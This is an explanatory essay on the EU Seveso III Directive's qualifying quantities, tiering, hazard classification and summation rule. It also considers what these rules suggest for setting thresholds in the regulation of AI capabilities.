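# Seveso qualifying quantities, the summation rule and substances generated in loss of process control, and what they offer as a precedent for AI capabilities

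## What the Seveso rules are for and what depends on a site's tier

The Seveso III Directive is the European Union's main law for preventing major industrial accidents involving dangerous substances and limiting the harm they cause. It applies to about 11,000 sites, including refineries and chemical works as well as many fuel depots, power stations and warehouses. The tonnage of dangerous substances on a site determines whether the law applies and, if so, whether the site falls in the lower tier or the upper tier, which has stricter duties.

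The Seveso rules are named after a town north of Milan. On 10 July 1976, a reaction ran out of control in neighbouring Meda, at the ICMESA chemical plant, which made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and bactericides. The plant released a cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic and persistent dioxin. The cloud exposed thousands of people and contaminated large areas, and a long clean-up followed (Magenta, *Seveso, 50 years on*, 2026).

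### Three directives

The European Community responded in 1982 with its first directive. According to Laurent, Pey and colleagues (2021), in *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives*, it required operators to write a safety report, assess possible accidents with their likely consequences and rough frequencies, and prepare emergency plans for the site. Local authorities had to plan for the area outside the site. Two more disasters soon led the Community to widen the directive. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released methyl isocyanate, and in 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Basel sent chemicals into the Rhine. Amendments then made clear that the directive covered storing dangerous substances as well as processing them.

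The first directive attached its duties to listed industrial activities, with separate rules for storage. The second, Seveso II (1996), attached them to the presence of dangerous substances above set quantities, wherever those substances were on the site and whatever the operator was doing with them. Laurent and colleagues, all process-safety specialists, sum up the principle as "larger quantities mean more controls". Seveso II also introduced the idea that a site's inventory includes substances that might form if a process ran out of control. Laurent and colleagues remark that this idea has hardly featured in official guidance or inspections.

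After accidents at Enschede, Baia Mare and Toulouse in 2000 and 2001, a 2003 amendment extended the rules to some mining operations, to explosives and fireworks, and to ammonium nitrate. Seveso III followed in 2012 and has applied since June 2015. It was mainly meant to align the list of substances with CLP, the EU regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, which sorts chemicals into hazard classes. Laurent and colleagues think Seveso III changed little of substance in existing national rules.

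### What the law regulates

Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, defines the terms used in the rest of the directive. The directive regulates the *establishment*, which is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. An *installation* is a technical unit within an establishment. The *operator* is the person or company that runs or controls the site or, where national law allows, whoever has decisive economic or technical power over it.

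The choice of unit affects how many sites a country reports. Under the first directive, Germany counted every installation separately, while other countries counted whole sites. The 1,828 "sites" Germany reported in 1996 therefore cannot sensibly be compared with France's 392.

A *dangerous substance* is anything that Annex I to the Directive covers, by name or through a category of hazard. It counts whether it is a raw material, product, by-product, residue or intermediate. For each entry, Annex I gives two *qualifying quantities* in tonnes, one at which lower-tier duties begin and a higher one for the upper tier.

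The Directive distinguishes *hazard* from *risk*. A hazard is an intrinsic property of a substance, or a physical situation, that could do damage. Risk is the likelihood of a specific effect within a specified period or in specified circumstances. Chlorine is equally hazardous in a sound tank and a corroded one, but the risk is much higher in the corroded tank. A site's tier depends on hazard, so two sites with the same inventory are in the same tier even if one is far better run.

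A *major accident* is an event, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at an establishment, involves at least one dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, and inside or outside the establishment. The law exempts some sites and activities regardless of the quantity of dangerous substances involved, including military sites, transport, pipelines between sites, offshore extraction and most mining.

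### What each tier has to do

Every operator in scope must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and must be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. A site's tier determines how much the operator has to write down, submit and rehearse.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of substances, quantities and surroundings | Yes | Yes |
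| Major-accident prevention policy | Yes, with some latitude over the management system behind it | Yes, with a full safety management system |
| Safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Internal emergency plan | No | Yes, with a test at least every three years |
| External emergency plan, which the authorities write | No | Yes, unless the safety report persuades the authority that none is necessary |
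| Normal maximum gap between site visits | Three years | One year |
| Information to the public | Basic facts, permanently available | Also safety instructions to people nearby without their asking, and the safety report and inventory on request |

The duties of lower-tier and upper-tier sites differ most in the safety report, which only upper-tier sites must produce. In Britain, which still uses the regulations written to implement Seveso III, the Health and Safety Executive's guide *Background for operators* describes the prevention policy as usually a short, simple document. The safety report has to describe the site and its surroundings, the processes, the full inventory, every major-accident scenario with its probability or the conditions under which it could occur, and the measures that would prevent or contain each one. British authorities also bill operators for the full cost of the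 time they spend on a site, and they have much more to read for an upper-tier site.

A new upper-tier site must submit its safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation starts, and the authority must give its conclusions before the operator goes ahead. If an expansion would move a lower-tier site into the upper tier, the operator must update the paperwork before making the change. A site can also move into the upper tier without any change to the plant or its stock, for example when regulators reclassify a substance. In that case, the operator has two years to produce a report.

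Authorities can enforce these rules by closing a site. They must forbid operation where safety measures are seriously deficient, and may forbid it where an operator has failed to submit required information on time. Prohibitions for serious deficiencies are rare. Nine member states imposed them on 67 establishments between 2019 and 2022, about 0.6% of the total, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

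### How many sites, and how the law stands now

That report, which the Commission published in September 2025, also has the latest detailed count. The 27 member states had 11,059 establishments in 2022, up 223 from 10,836 in 2018 (the Commission's text gives the increase as 168, which does not fit its totals). On average over the period, 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier, or roughly 4,750 and 6,300 of the 2022 total. Germany had about a third of all establishments. The largest category was power generation and supply, at 15%, followed by fuel storage at 11%. Inspections were somewhat less frequent than the standard intervals, with 65% of upper-tier sites visited at least once a year. The rest came under programmes that set the frequency by appraising each site's hazards, which the Directive permits.

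It is hard to establish whether the regime works. The European Commission counts 62 major accidents in the four years and treats this low frequency as evidence that the Directive contributes significantly to safety. Its figures are incomplete, however, because reports can take two years to appear. Laurent and colleagues studied France, Germany, Italy and Spain over a much longer period and found it difficult to draw any conclusion about the Directive's effect on accidents, though their highlights state that accidents had not fallen in number or severity. It seems fair to say that the rules are valuable because they force companies to examine their own plants, but that nobody has reliably measured how many accidents this prevents.

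The Commission proposed no amendment in 2025, but it promised better enforcement and simpler reporting by member states, and named batteries and hydrogen as critical concerns. In July 2026, on the fiftieth anniversary of the accident, it promised to keep the framework "fit for purpose", as quoted in AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*, but again proposed no revision. On 1 October it referred Finland to the EU's Court of Justice over national rules, including those on inspections and public access to information, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU countries face court over landfill waste, accidents, and dolphins* (2026). It referred Poland in November, partly over the content and public availability of safety reports, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), a notice from a European documentation centre in Spain.

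The Commission can update Annexes II to VI by itself to keep up with technical progress. But it can't update Annex I, which lists the substances and their qualifying quantities, so changing a quantity takes new legislation.

### Why tonnes

Tonnage is a crude measure of hazard, but it is easier to apply than the obvious alternative, which is to estimate each site's risk and regulate the riskiest sites most heavily. Risk estimates are expensive and open to argument. Laurent and colleagues observe that risk assessment in practice is often only qualitative, and that it is fallible even when it is quantitative. If risk determined the tier, an operator would also have to do much of the work of a safety report just to learn whether one was due.

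A quantity avoids most of this. The operator knows it before anything goes wrong, and usually before operation starts, because tanks and warehouses have a planned capacity. The European Parliament and Council therefore made it part of the notification duty. Operators must report the identity, quantity and physical form of each substance a reasonable time before construction or operation starts, and give notice before any significant change. Other people can also check the figure. Inspectors have to verify that an operator's reports match conditions on the site, and even two people with opposite interests can agree that a stock of 60 tonnes doesn't match a notification of 40.

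Tonnage leaves out a great deal, including the quality of a site's management, the strength of its tanks and the distance to the nearest school. It also gives operators a reason to hold slightly less than a qualifying quantity. The Directive leaves room for judgement on some of the missing information after tonnage has settled the tier. Land-use rules deal with distance, and authorities can waive an external emergency plan and set inspection frequency by each site's hazards and record. Article 4 also allows the Commission to propose removing a substance from the Directive if no amount of it could in practice cause a major accident.

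Accident records offer some support for sorting sites this way. Most of the events that member states published for 2019 to 2022 took place at upper-tier sites, although most sites are lower-tier. The support is weak because the quantity of substance involved is one of the criteria for reporting an accident, and sites with large stocks meet it more easily.

Tonnage loses its advantages in one case. Under Article 3(12), a dangerous substance counts as present if it is actually there, if the operator anticipates that it will be, or if it is "reasonable to foresee" that it may be generated during loss of control of the processes. Substances in the last group are not stored or delivered, so an inspector cannot weigh them, and the operator has to work out on paper what might form and how much. The dioxin of 1976 was a substance of this sort, because it was not the plant's intended product.

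### The question for AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar gap between what they put in and what may come out. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and a *training run* is the long computation that adjusts them until the model predicts text well or succeeds at the tasks it practises on. Developers choose the data and the amount of computation, but they do not build in the model's *capabilities*, the things it can do, one by one. They discover or confirm many of these, such as finding security flaws in software, only through *evaluation*, which means testing the model and scoring the results. A *threshold* is the level at which a developer becomes subject to further requirements, as a chemical site does at a qualifying quantity. Existing AI rules set some thresholds by amount of computation and others by capability.

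Computation resembles tonnage in that a developer plans it in advance and an outsider could in principle audit it. An unplanned dangerous capability is more like the dioxin at Seveso, except that it can appear even when a training run goes as intended. Seveso III makes operators count certain substances that are not on the site and would be there only if something went wrong. Could a law make AI developers count capabilities that a model does not yet have, and what would they have to know beforehand for the count to be meaningful?

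## Sorting the inventory into named substances and hazard categories

To determine a site's tier, the operator starts with the substances on the site now and those it expects to hold. For each substance, the operator needs a quantity, a classification under CLP, and the pair of qualifying quantities that the tables list for that classification or for the substance by name. Substances that only an accident would generate must go through the same tables later.

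### Counting what is on the site

Under Note 3 to Annex I, operators must use the maximum quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time across the whole establishment, not an average. A plant that normally holds 6 tonnes of chlorine but builds up to 12 tonnes before each summer shutdown has to count 12, which exceeds the lower-tier quantity of 10.

Much of the practical interpretation is in the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), which the Commission worked out with national authorities. The answers are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Directive means. They allow no grace period, so a site that exceeds a quantity for a few months falls under the Directive for those months. In one example, a warehouse held 20 tonnes of goods in the most acutely toxic category, and the operator claimed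 that 16 of them were only in transit. The group counted all 20, which is enough for the upper tier. Counting only the other 4 would have kept the warehouse out of the Directive altogether.

Other answers are more lenient. Kerosene in an airport's storage tanks and pipes counts, but fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft does not. Depending on the site and national practice, the quantity counted for a store may be the stock the operator expects to hold, the capacity of the tanks or the amount a permit allows.

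Under the 2% rule, also in Note 3, an operator may ignore a quantity of up to 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity if its location means it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, that means up to 200 kg when testing for the lower tier and 500 kg when testing for the upper. In *FAQs by Regulation*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks for a risk assessment to show that the location meets this condition. It declines to give a safe separation distance because too much depends on the substances and the scenario.

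The Expert Group lets an operator ignore an isolated amount even when there is more of the same substance elsewhere on the site. HSE, on the other hand, does not let an operator ignore a stock by dividing it among small vessels, and requires the total. It is not obvious how the two answers would apply to twenty scattered drums. In any case the rule only affects the tier, and an upper-tier site's safety report still has to mention the small quantities and explain why they are harmless. (German guidance also uses the 2% figure as a precondition for counting generated substances.)

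### Finding the right entry

CLP gives many substances a *harmonised* classification, which applies throughout the EU. Suppliers must themselves classify any further hazards they know of. In *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 23 du CLP concernant la classification des substances*, a study for the French risk institute Ineris, Duffort (2026) therefore reminds operators to work from the supplier's safety data sheet rather than the harmonised list alone.

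With the classification in hand, the operator turns to Annex I, where the European Union lists dangerous substances in two parts. Part 1 contains the hazard categories, in four sections:

- H, for health, covers acute poisons and substances that can damage an organ after a single exposure.
- P, for physical hazards, covers explosives, flammable and oxidising substances, and materials that ignite or decompose by themselves.
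- E, for the environment, covers substances toxic to aquatic life. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Seveso II was the first of the directives to include substances for this hazard alone.
- O, for other hazards, covers substances that react dangerously with water.

Many CLP hazards have no Seveso category. Toxicity to reproduction is one, so a substance classified only for that hazard doesn't count unless it appears in Part 2.

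Part 2 has 48 entries for named substances and groups of substances. If a substance appears in both parts, the Part 2 quantities apply, whether they are lower or higher than those for its category. Seven entries with a special note are exceptions and can revert to the lowest applicable quantity. The table shows how far the named quantities can depart from those for the categories. Its last column gives the quantities each substance's category would have implied under Seveso II, when officials set most of these figures.

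| Entry | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) | Category alone, under Seveso II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dioxins and furans, as TCDD equivalent | None | 0.001 (1 kg) | No official classification |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 | 5 / 20 |
| Acute toxic category 1 (a Part 1 category) | 5 | 20 | – |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 | 10 / 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 | 50 / 200 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 | 10 / 50 for petrol |

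The upper-tier quantity for petroleum products is 25 million times the one for dioxins. If an entry has no lower-tier quantity, as with dioxins, no duties apply until the site reaches the upper-tier quantity, when they all apply at once. "TCDD equivalent" means that the operator weights the amount of each related compound by its toxicity relative to TCDD before adding them up. Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive* reports that about 2.5 kg of TCDD escaped in the 1976 accident, which is two and a half times today's upper-tier quantity.

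Some entries cover a group of substances, and the operator has to add their quantities together. HSE gives the example of a site with 0.3 tonnes of 2-naphthylamine and 0.2 tonnes of dimethyl sulphate. Both are on the list of named carcinogens, so together they reach that entry's lower-tier quantity of 0.5 tonnes, even though one is mainly a hazard to aquatic life and the other a poison.

### Hard cases

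Most industrial materials are mixtures. Under Note 2, a mixture counts like a pure substance if its concentration stays within the limits CLP sets for the hazard. The operator then counts the weight of the whole mixture, not just the dangerous ingredient. According to European Aluminium's *Guidance Note on Lead Environmental Classification* (2024), an aluminium alloy with at least 2.5% lead now belongs to the more severe of the two aquatic categories in Part 1, which has quantities of 100 and 200 tonnes. A foundry with 100 tonnes of such alloy is therefore a lower-tier site, even if only 2.5 tonnes of it is lead. An alloy with between 0.25% and 2.5% lead falls in the milder category, at 200 and 500 tonnes, and one with less lead doesn't count.

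Waste is harder to classify because CLP does not cover it and its composition may change from one delivery to the next. Note 5 requires operators to assign such material provisionally to the most analogous category or named substance, if it has equivalent potential for a major accident under the conditions on the site. The Expert Group suggests trying the CLP procedure for mixtures first. If that fails, the operator can use other information, such as the waste's origin, practical experience, tests or its transport classification. The same approach applies to contaminated soil once someone digs it up to store or process it, but soil still in the ground does not bring a site under the Directive. Assignment by analogy lets operators classify material that nobody has properly characterised, but the result depends a good deal on the judgement of the person who draws the analogy.

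Under Note 6, a substance with several hazards takes the lowest of the quantities that apply to it. Ozone, which received a harmonised classification in 2025, is an oxidising gas (50 and 200 tonnes), very toxic to aquatic life (100 and 200) and acutely toxic in category 1 (5 and 20), so its quantities are 5 and 20 tonnes. The other classifications still matter when an operator adds up fractions for different substances, because health, physical and environmental hazards are summed separately.

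Flammable liquids are unusual in that the category can depend on what the operator is doing with them. Part 1 divides them as follows:

- P5a, with quantities of 10 and 50 tonnes, is for the most flammable liquids, and for less flammable ones that the operator keeps above their boiling point.
- P5b, with quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes, is for the less flammable ones where conditions such as high pressure or temperature may create a major-accident hazard.
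- P5c, with quantities of 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes, is for the less flammable ones in all other circumstances.

The Expert Group gives the example of a site with 5,015 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene, of which 5,000 are in ordinary storage, 10 are under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 are in use above the boiling point. It tells the operator to treat these as three different substances. The 5,000 tonnes are enough to make the site lower-tier. If the hottest 5 tonnes had determined the category of the whole stock, the site would have held a hundred times the upper-tier quantity. Where conditions fluctuate, the group advises operators to assume the worst conditions.

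This rule is sensible because a liquid above its boiling point poses a different hazard. Much of it can flash into vapour when a vessel fails. But the rule means an inspector needs to know the temperature and pressure in the vessel as well as the weight, and has to judge whether the conditions "may create major-accident hazards".

### Where the quantities came from

According to Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, the first directive relied mainly on a list of 180 named substances. A list is clear, but someone has to maintain it, and every addition can become a political dispute. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the control of major-accident hazards* (1994), the draft of Seveso II, called it "inflexible and technically unsound" to list some undertakings while leaving out others with identical hazards. Hazard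 categories fix that problem, since a new chemical with a known property falls into one without a new law, but someone has to set a threshold in tonnes for a category as broad as "toxic".

The Commission had paid for two studies of the question. In 1985, V.C. Marshall of the University of Bradford defined a threshold as the mass at which a substance acquires the potential for a major accident, and admitted that no single figure could express that potential. Marshall combined accident records with measures of severity, and Wood can more or less trace the quantities for flammables and explosives back to this work. In 1989, the Italian consultant G. Bello and colleagues started from physical models and checked them against accident records. They found that the critical mass for a toxic substance also depended on the scenario, including the weather, the roughness of the ground and any obstacles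 in the cloud's path.

A calculation like that cannot produce a single number per category. Wood, who worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is "no clear explanation" for the quantities for toxic categories. Wood finds it most plausible that experts made cautious guesses about an average minimum for some important poisons, perhaps taking into account past accidents and the size of the smallest containers.

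The reasons for the named substances' quantities are better documented, because Smeder reviewed them one by one for the Commission. Many are political or practical. Chlorine got lower quantities than its category because it was widely used and had a bad accident record, with involvement in 11% of the accidents in the EU's database up to 1993. Bromine was classified as more toxic than chlorine, but an expert group judged it less likely to cause a major accident and gave it higher quantities, 20 and 100 tonnes. Phosgene's quantities were set because of politics and the very low concentration at which it becomes immediately dangerous. Methyl isocyanate kept its figure of 150 kg because of Bhopal.

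Negotiators settled on quantities of 500 and 5,000 tonnes for methanol as a compromise. The quantities would have been 50 and 200 tonnes if it were treated as a toxic substance, which would have brought in a great many users, and 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes if it were treated as a flammable liquid. Negotiators kept petrol's quantities high to limit the number of installations covered, and the Expert Group confirms that the aim was to exclude small petrol stations, whose technology is highly standardised. They doubled the lower-tier quantity for arsenic pentoxide from half a tonne to one tonne after complaints that too many sites would be in scope.

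Substances were sometimes listed on little evidence, as with carcinogens. Governments wanted to cover only those that could cause cancer after a single exposure, such as might happen in an accident. An expert working group screened 73 candidates but could not confirm that any known carcinogen did this, so it selected seven for their potency and persistence in the body. The qualifying quantity for the listed carcinogens was 1 kg in Seveso II. It is now half a tonne for the lower tier and two tonnes for the upper.

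The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* proposes a more principled basis, "Equivalence of Harm", meaning that threshold quantities within each category should cause the same degree of harm. The European thresholds are not guaranteed to meet that standard, and Smeder warns that they are not necessarily the smallest amounts that could cause a major accident. They are better understood as agreed quantities at which extra work is required. Even so, Wood found that hardly anyone had challenged them, except for a few substances. If a law on AI capabilities needed thresholds, this would be mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a threshold can be useful without much theory behind it, although the people who set the European ones had a database of accidents to argue from.

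### When the classification changes

Annex I relies on CLP classifications, so its coverage can change without new legislation, and a reclassification can move a site between tiers. The EU revises the harmonised list regularly. The 23rd update adds 22 entries and replaces 10. Duffort reviewed the consequences for Seveso and found that eight of the new entries have a hazard that the Directive covers. Among the ten replacements, the herbicide clopyralid enters the Directive's scope, tetraphosphorus trisulphide leaves it, and three substances get lower qualifying quantities.

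One of the three is isophorone diisocyanate, an ingredient of tough coatings. It moves from acute toxicity category 3 to category 1, so its lower-tier and upper-tier qualifying quantities fall from 50 and 200 tonnes to 5 and 20. A coatings plant with 30 tonnes of it, and no significant quantity of any other dangerous substance, is outside the Directive until the end of January 2027. On 1 February it goes straight to the upper tier, although its inventory hasn't changed.

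An earlier update had a broader reach. From 1 September 2025 it brought in ordinary lead in pieces of a millimetre or more (Troise, 2024, *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 21 du CLP concernant la classification des substances*), which is why the aluminium industry is worried about alloys. British law calls sites that change tier through reclassification "other establishments", and HSE expects companies to notice a reclassification themselves and send in a new notification.

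Reclassification is a strength when new data reveal a real danger of accidents, but less clearly so when they don't. In 2004 the EU moved chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic", and some in industry objected that this could bring many electroplating works under Seveso even though they posed no major hazard. Wood points out that even if they were right, nobody could depart from the classification without new legislation. Sharp boundaries cause similar trouble. Pentane boils at about 35 or 36°C depending on the form and the test, and under Seveso II that one-degree difference determined whether the upper-tier quantity was 50 tonnes or 50,000.

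### Getting a substance out

The European Commission anticipated this in its draft of Seveso III, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which noted that reclassifications would "automatically" alter the law's scope. The draft named a few substances, including ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, so that they would keep their old quantities. For the rest, it proposed corrections. The Commission could have exempted a substance across the EU without full legislation, member states could have exempted individual sites on common criteria, and a safeguard would have let hazards be added if the categories had missed them.

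Article 4, in its final form, is much narrower. It requires the Commission to assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release that could create a major accident, under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. The assessment can draw on the substance's physical form, how readily it disperses, its maximum concentration in mixtures and, where appropriate, its packaging. A member state that wants an exclusion must send supporting data, including how the substance behaves in an accident such as a fire. The Commission had AMEC develop a method for these assessments, *Development of an assessment methodology under Article 4 of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2014), which has a separate annex on environmental consequences.

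Even a substance that meets the standard for exclusion stays in the Directive until new legislation removes it. HSE describes the standard as very high and notes that no member state can exclude a substance alone, so a government proposing an exclusion needs support from others. Article 4 also makes no provision for an operator who thinks a substance is dangerous in general but harmless in the form or amount found on one particular site. Seveso II had a limited concession of that sort, which let authorities shorten an upper-tier site's safety report. They had used it only 12 times by 2009, probably because operators still had to write a report and undergo inspections.

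Tetraphosphorus trisulphide is leaving Seveso by a much easier route. Its new classification contains no hazard that Part 1 covers, so nobody had to show that it could not cause a major accident. An industry that wants a substance out of Seveso therefore has a better chance while experts are still deciding its classification under CLP, because they argue about its properties and hardly at all about accidents.

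## Adding quantities with the summation rule

The summation rule, in Note 4 to Annex I, closes a large gap that the Directive would have if operators only compared substances with their qualifying quantities one at a time. Without the rule, a warehouse could hold 4.9 tonnes each of ten different poisons from acute toxic category 1 and stay out of scope, because none of them reached 5 tonnes. The total would be 49 tonnes, more than twice the upper-tier quantity for that category.

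### The formula

The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its qualifying quantity, adds up the fractions, and checks whether the total reaches 1:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Each q is the number of tonnes of a substance on the site, and each Q is the qualifying quantity for that substance. The rule applies when no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity for the tier in question. Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, once with lower-tier quantities and once with upper-tier ones. A site is in a tier if any of the three sums for that tier reaches 1.

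The health sum covers categories H1 to H3, the physical sum P1 to P8, and the environmental sum E1 and E2. Named substances count towards every sum that matches their hazards. Substances that react dangerously with water (section O) count towards a sum only if they have another hazard. Otherwise, operators compare them only with their own qualifying quantities. HSE tells operators to leave named substances out of the sums if they have none of the hazards in Part 1.

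A substance with several hazards can appear in several sums. If it is unnamed, the operator uses the lowest quantity that applies within each group. Two tonnes of ozone, for example, add 2/5 = 0.4 to the lower-tier health sum, 2/50 = 0.04 to the physical sum and 2/100 = 0.02 to the environmental sum. A named substance generally keeps its Part 2 quantity in every sum, so a tonne of chlorine adds 0.1 to each lower-tier sum in which it appears.

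The 2% rule also applies to each sum separately. Suppose a site has 1.5 tonnes of an unnamed liquid that is both acutely toxic in category 2 and very toxic to aquatic life, kept where it could not start an accident elsewhere. That is 3% of the lower-tier quantity for its acute toxicity but 1.5% of the lower-tier quantity for its aquatic hazard. According to the Seveso Expert Group, the operator counts the liquid in the health sum and leaves it out of the environmental one.

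### Official examples

The Expert Group considered a company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. Both are named in Part 2, with qualifying quantities of 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 50 tonnes for the upper tier, so neither reaches the lower tier alone. The group concluded that the summation rule applies to two Part 2 substances, because a substance named there still has its hazard classification. The lower-tier sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6 and the upper-tier sum is 4/50 + 4/50 = 0.16, so the site is lower-tier.

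In HSE's example, a site holds 10 tonnes of acetylene, a named substance, and 20 tonnes of unnamed flammable gases. Each stock exceeds its own lower-tier quantity, so the site is at least lower-tier. The operator still has to check whether the two together reach the upper tier. Both have an upper-tier quantity of 50 tonnes, so the sum is 10/50 + 20/50 = 0.6, which is below 1, and the site remains lower-tier. Another 20 tonnes of the unnamed gases would raise the sum to exactly 1 and make the site upper-tier.

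The rule can also apply to a single substance held under different conditions. In the Expert Group's o-xylene case, the operator adds a fraction for each of the three sets of conditions. The lower-tier sum is 5,000/5,000 + 10/50 + 5/10 = 1.7, and the upper-tier sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25. In the upper-tier sum, the 5 tonnes above their boiling point contribute as much as the 5,000 tonnes in ordinary storage.

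### An invented site

A hypothetical company supplies chemicals for water treatment. At its fullest, its site holds 4 tonnes of chlorine, 20 tonnes of unnamed substances in acute toxic category 2, and 50 tonnes of substances in category E1, the more severe of the two aquatic categories. The E1 substances include 21 tonnes of a 12.5% solution of sodium hypochlorite, which is strong bleach. Annex I's named entry for hypochlorite mixtures covers only those with less than 5% active chlorine, so the ordinary E1 qualifying quantities apply to this solution. For simplicity, we assume the unnamed substances have no other relevant hazards.

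| Substance | Tonnes | Health sum, lower tier | Environmental sum, lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 4 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Acute toxic category 2 | 20 | 20/50 = 0.4 | – |
| Category E1, including the bleach | 50 | – | 50/100 = 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Chlorine is also an oxidising gas, so the physical sum is 0.4. The upper-tier sums are only 0.26 for health and 0.41 for the environment. The site is therefore outside the Directive, but one more tonne of chlorine would bring the lower-tier environmental sum to 1, and bleach gives off chlorine if it mixes with acid.

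The Expert Group has ruled out the easier method of adding the tonnages together and dividing by the category's qualifying quantity. Here that method would give (4 + 20)/50 = 0.48 for health and (4 + 50)/100 = 0.54 for the environment. The summation rule gives higher figures only because chlorine has its own, lower qualifying quantity.

### What the sum assumes

The sum weights each tonne of a substance by 1/Q. It is easy to calculate and check, but it measures hazard well only if several assumptions hold.

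The summation rule assumes that hazard grows in proportion to quantity, which isn't true of explosives. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the mass, so an explosion of 8 tonnes reaches only about twice as far as one of 1 tonne and covers about four times the area. The rule gives the same score to a site with eight well-separated 1-tonne stores and a site with a single 8-tonne store, even though the eight stores endanger more ground in total and the single store could produce a larger explosion.

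The sum also treats a given fraction as meaning the same for every substance, which it can't. In the lower-tier sum, a tonne of ethylene oxide counts for twice as much as a tonne of chlorine, because their qualifying quantities are 5 and 10 tonnes. In the upper-tier sum the quantities are 50 and 25 tonnes, so chlorine counts for twice as much as ethylene oxide. If the fractions measured potential harm on one scale, the order would not depend on the tier. The reversal is less surprising given how negotiators arrived at many of the quantities. Anyone adding fractions of AI thresholds would also have to justify the weights.

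The rule also produces an odd result for named substances. Chlorine's qualifying quantities are low largely because of its record of accidents as a toxic gas, but the same quantities apply in the environmental sum. An unnamed substance with the same aquatic hazard would have a lower-tier quantity of 100 tonnes instead of 10. If that quantity applied to chlorine, the invented site's 4 tonnes would add 0.04 to the environmental sum instead of 0.4, and the site would have far more room to expand.

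Six named entries, including methyl isocyanate, have no lower-tier quantity, and Note 4 does not specify what to divide their amounts by in the lower-tier sum. On a literal reading, 140 kg of methyl isocyanate would add 0.93 to the upper-tier health sum and nothing to the lower-tier one.

The rule also sums the three groups separately. If the invented site had to add everything together, counting chlorine once, its total would be 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 and it would be lower-tier. There is a reasonable case for separate sums, because a toxic cloud, an explosion and a spill into a river do different kinds of damage, and a common sum would need a rule to avoid counting substances with several hazards two or three times.

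However, accidents don't always fit this division. BARPI's *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026), the annual survey by the French environment ministry's accident bureau, describes a June 2025 fire at a hazardous-waste site near Marseille that led to both a public-health precaution and water pollution. Authorities confined 1,900 people indoors for more than ten hours. Water from the firefighting polluted a canal that runs into a coastal lagoon, where authorities banned swimming and fishing for ten days.

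Finally, the sum ignores where substances are stored and how they might interact. Apart from the 2% rule, it makes no difference whether the invented site keeps its chlorine in one tank or in two at opposite ends. It also makes no difference whether the bleach is next to a store of hydrochloric acid. The acid itself adds nothing to the sum, because Annex I lists hydrogen chloride only as a liquefied gas. Castro Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria*, describe the neglect of interactions between stored substances as a limitation of the Seveso framework, although their own index omits them too. The generated-substances rule makes up for some of this, but only if the operator recognises that a dangerous mixture is foreseeable.

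The calculation also covers only one establishment at a time. Two neighbouring companies with sums of 0.9 each are both outside the Directive, even if a fire at one could easily spread to the other.

The summation rule exaggerates the hazard by adding stocks that could never be involved in the same accident, and understates it by ignoring reactions between substances. A sum of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a site is safer than one with a sum of 1.1.

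### Accidents at sites below the quantities

Castro Rodriguez and colleagues, engineers at the Politecnico di Torino, argue that the Directive leaves out sites that could have a major accident by its own criteria. Member states must report an accident at a Seveso site to the Commission if it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance. But every lower-tier quantity is at least 10% of the corresponding upper-tier quantity. A site that holds between 5% and 10% of an upper-tier quantity, and little of any other dangerous substance, is therefore outside both tiers, although losing its whole stock would meet the reporting criterion.

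For chlorine, 5% of the upper-tier quantity is 1.25 tonnes. The invented site has more than three times that much.

The engineers propose an index that any plant could calculate, whether or not it is a Seveso site. The index is the highest of the same three sums, calculated with upper-tier quantities. They regard a plant that scores below 0.05 as a minor risk, and they sort plants above that into bands of increasing concern. The invented site would score 0.41, in a band that contains both lower-tier sites and sites outside the Directive.

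Their two worked cases are less convincing because some of the quantities do not match Annex I. They give methanol an upper-tier quantity of 200 tonnes, but its named entry is 5,000, and they give heavy fuel oil 500 tonnes instead of 25,000. With the listed quantity, the 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil at their power plant would score 0.8, not 40. These errors do not affect their argument about the 5% criterion, but that argument is about what could happen, and they do not count any accidents.

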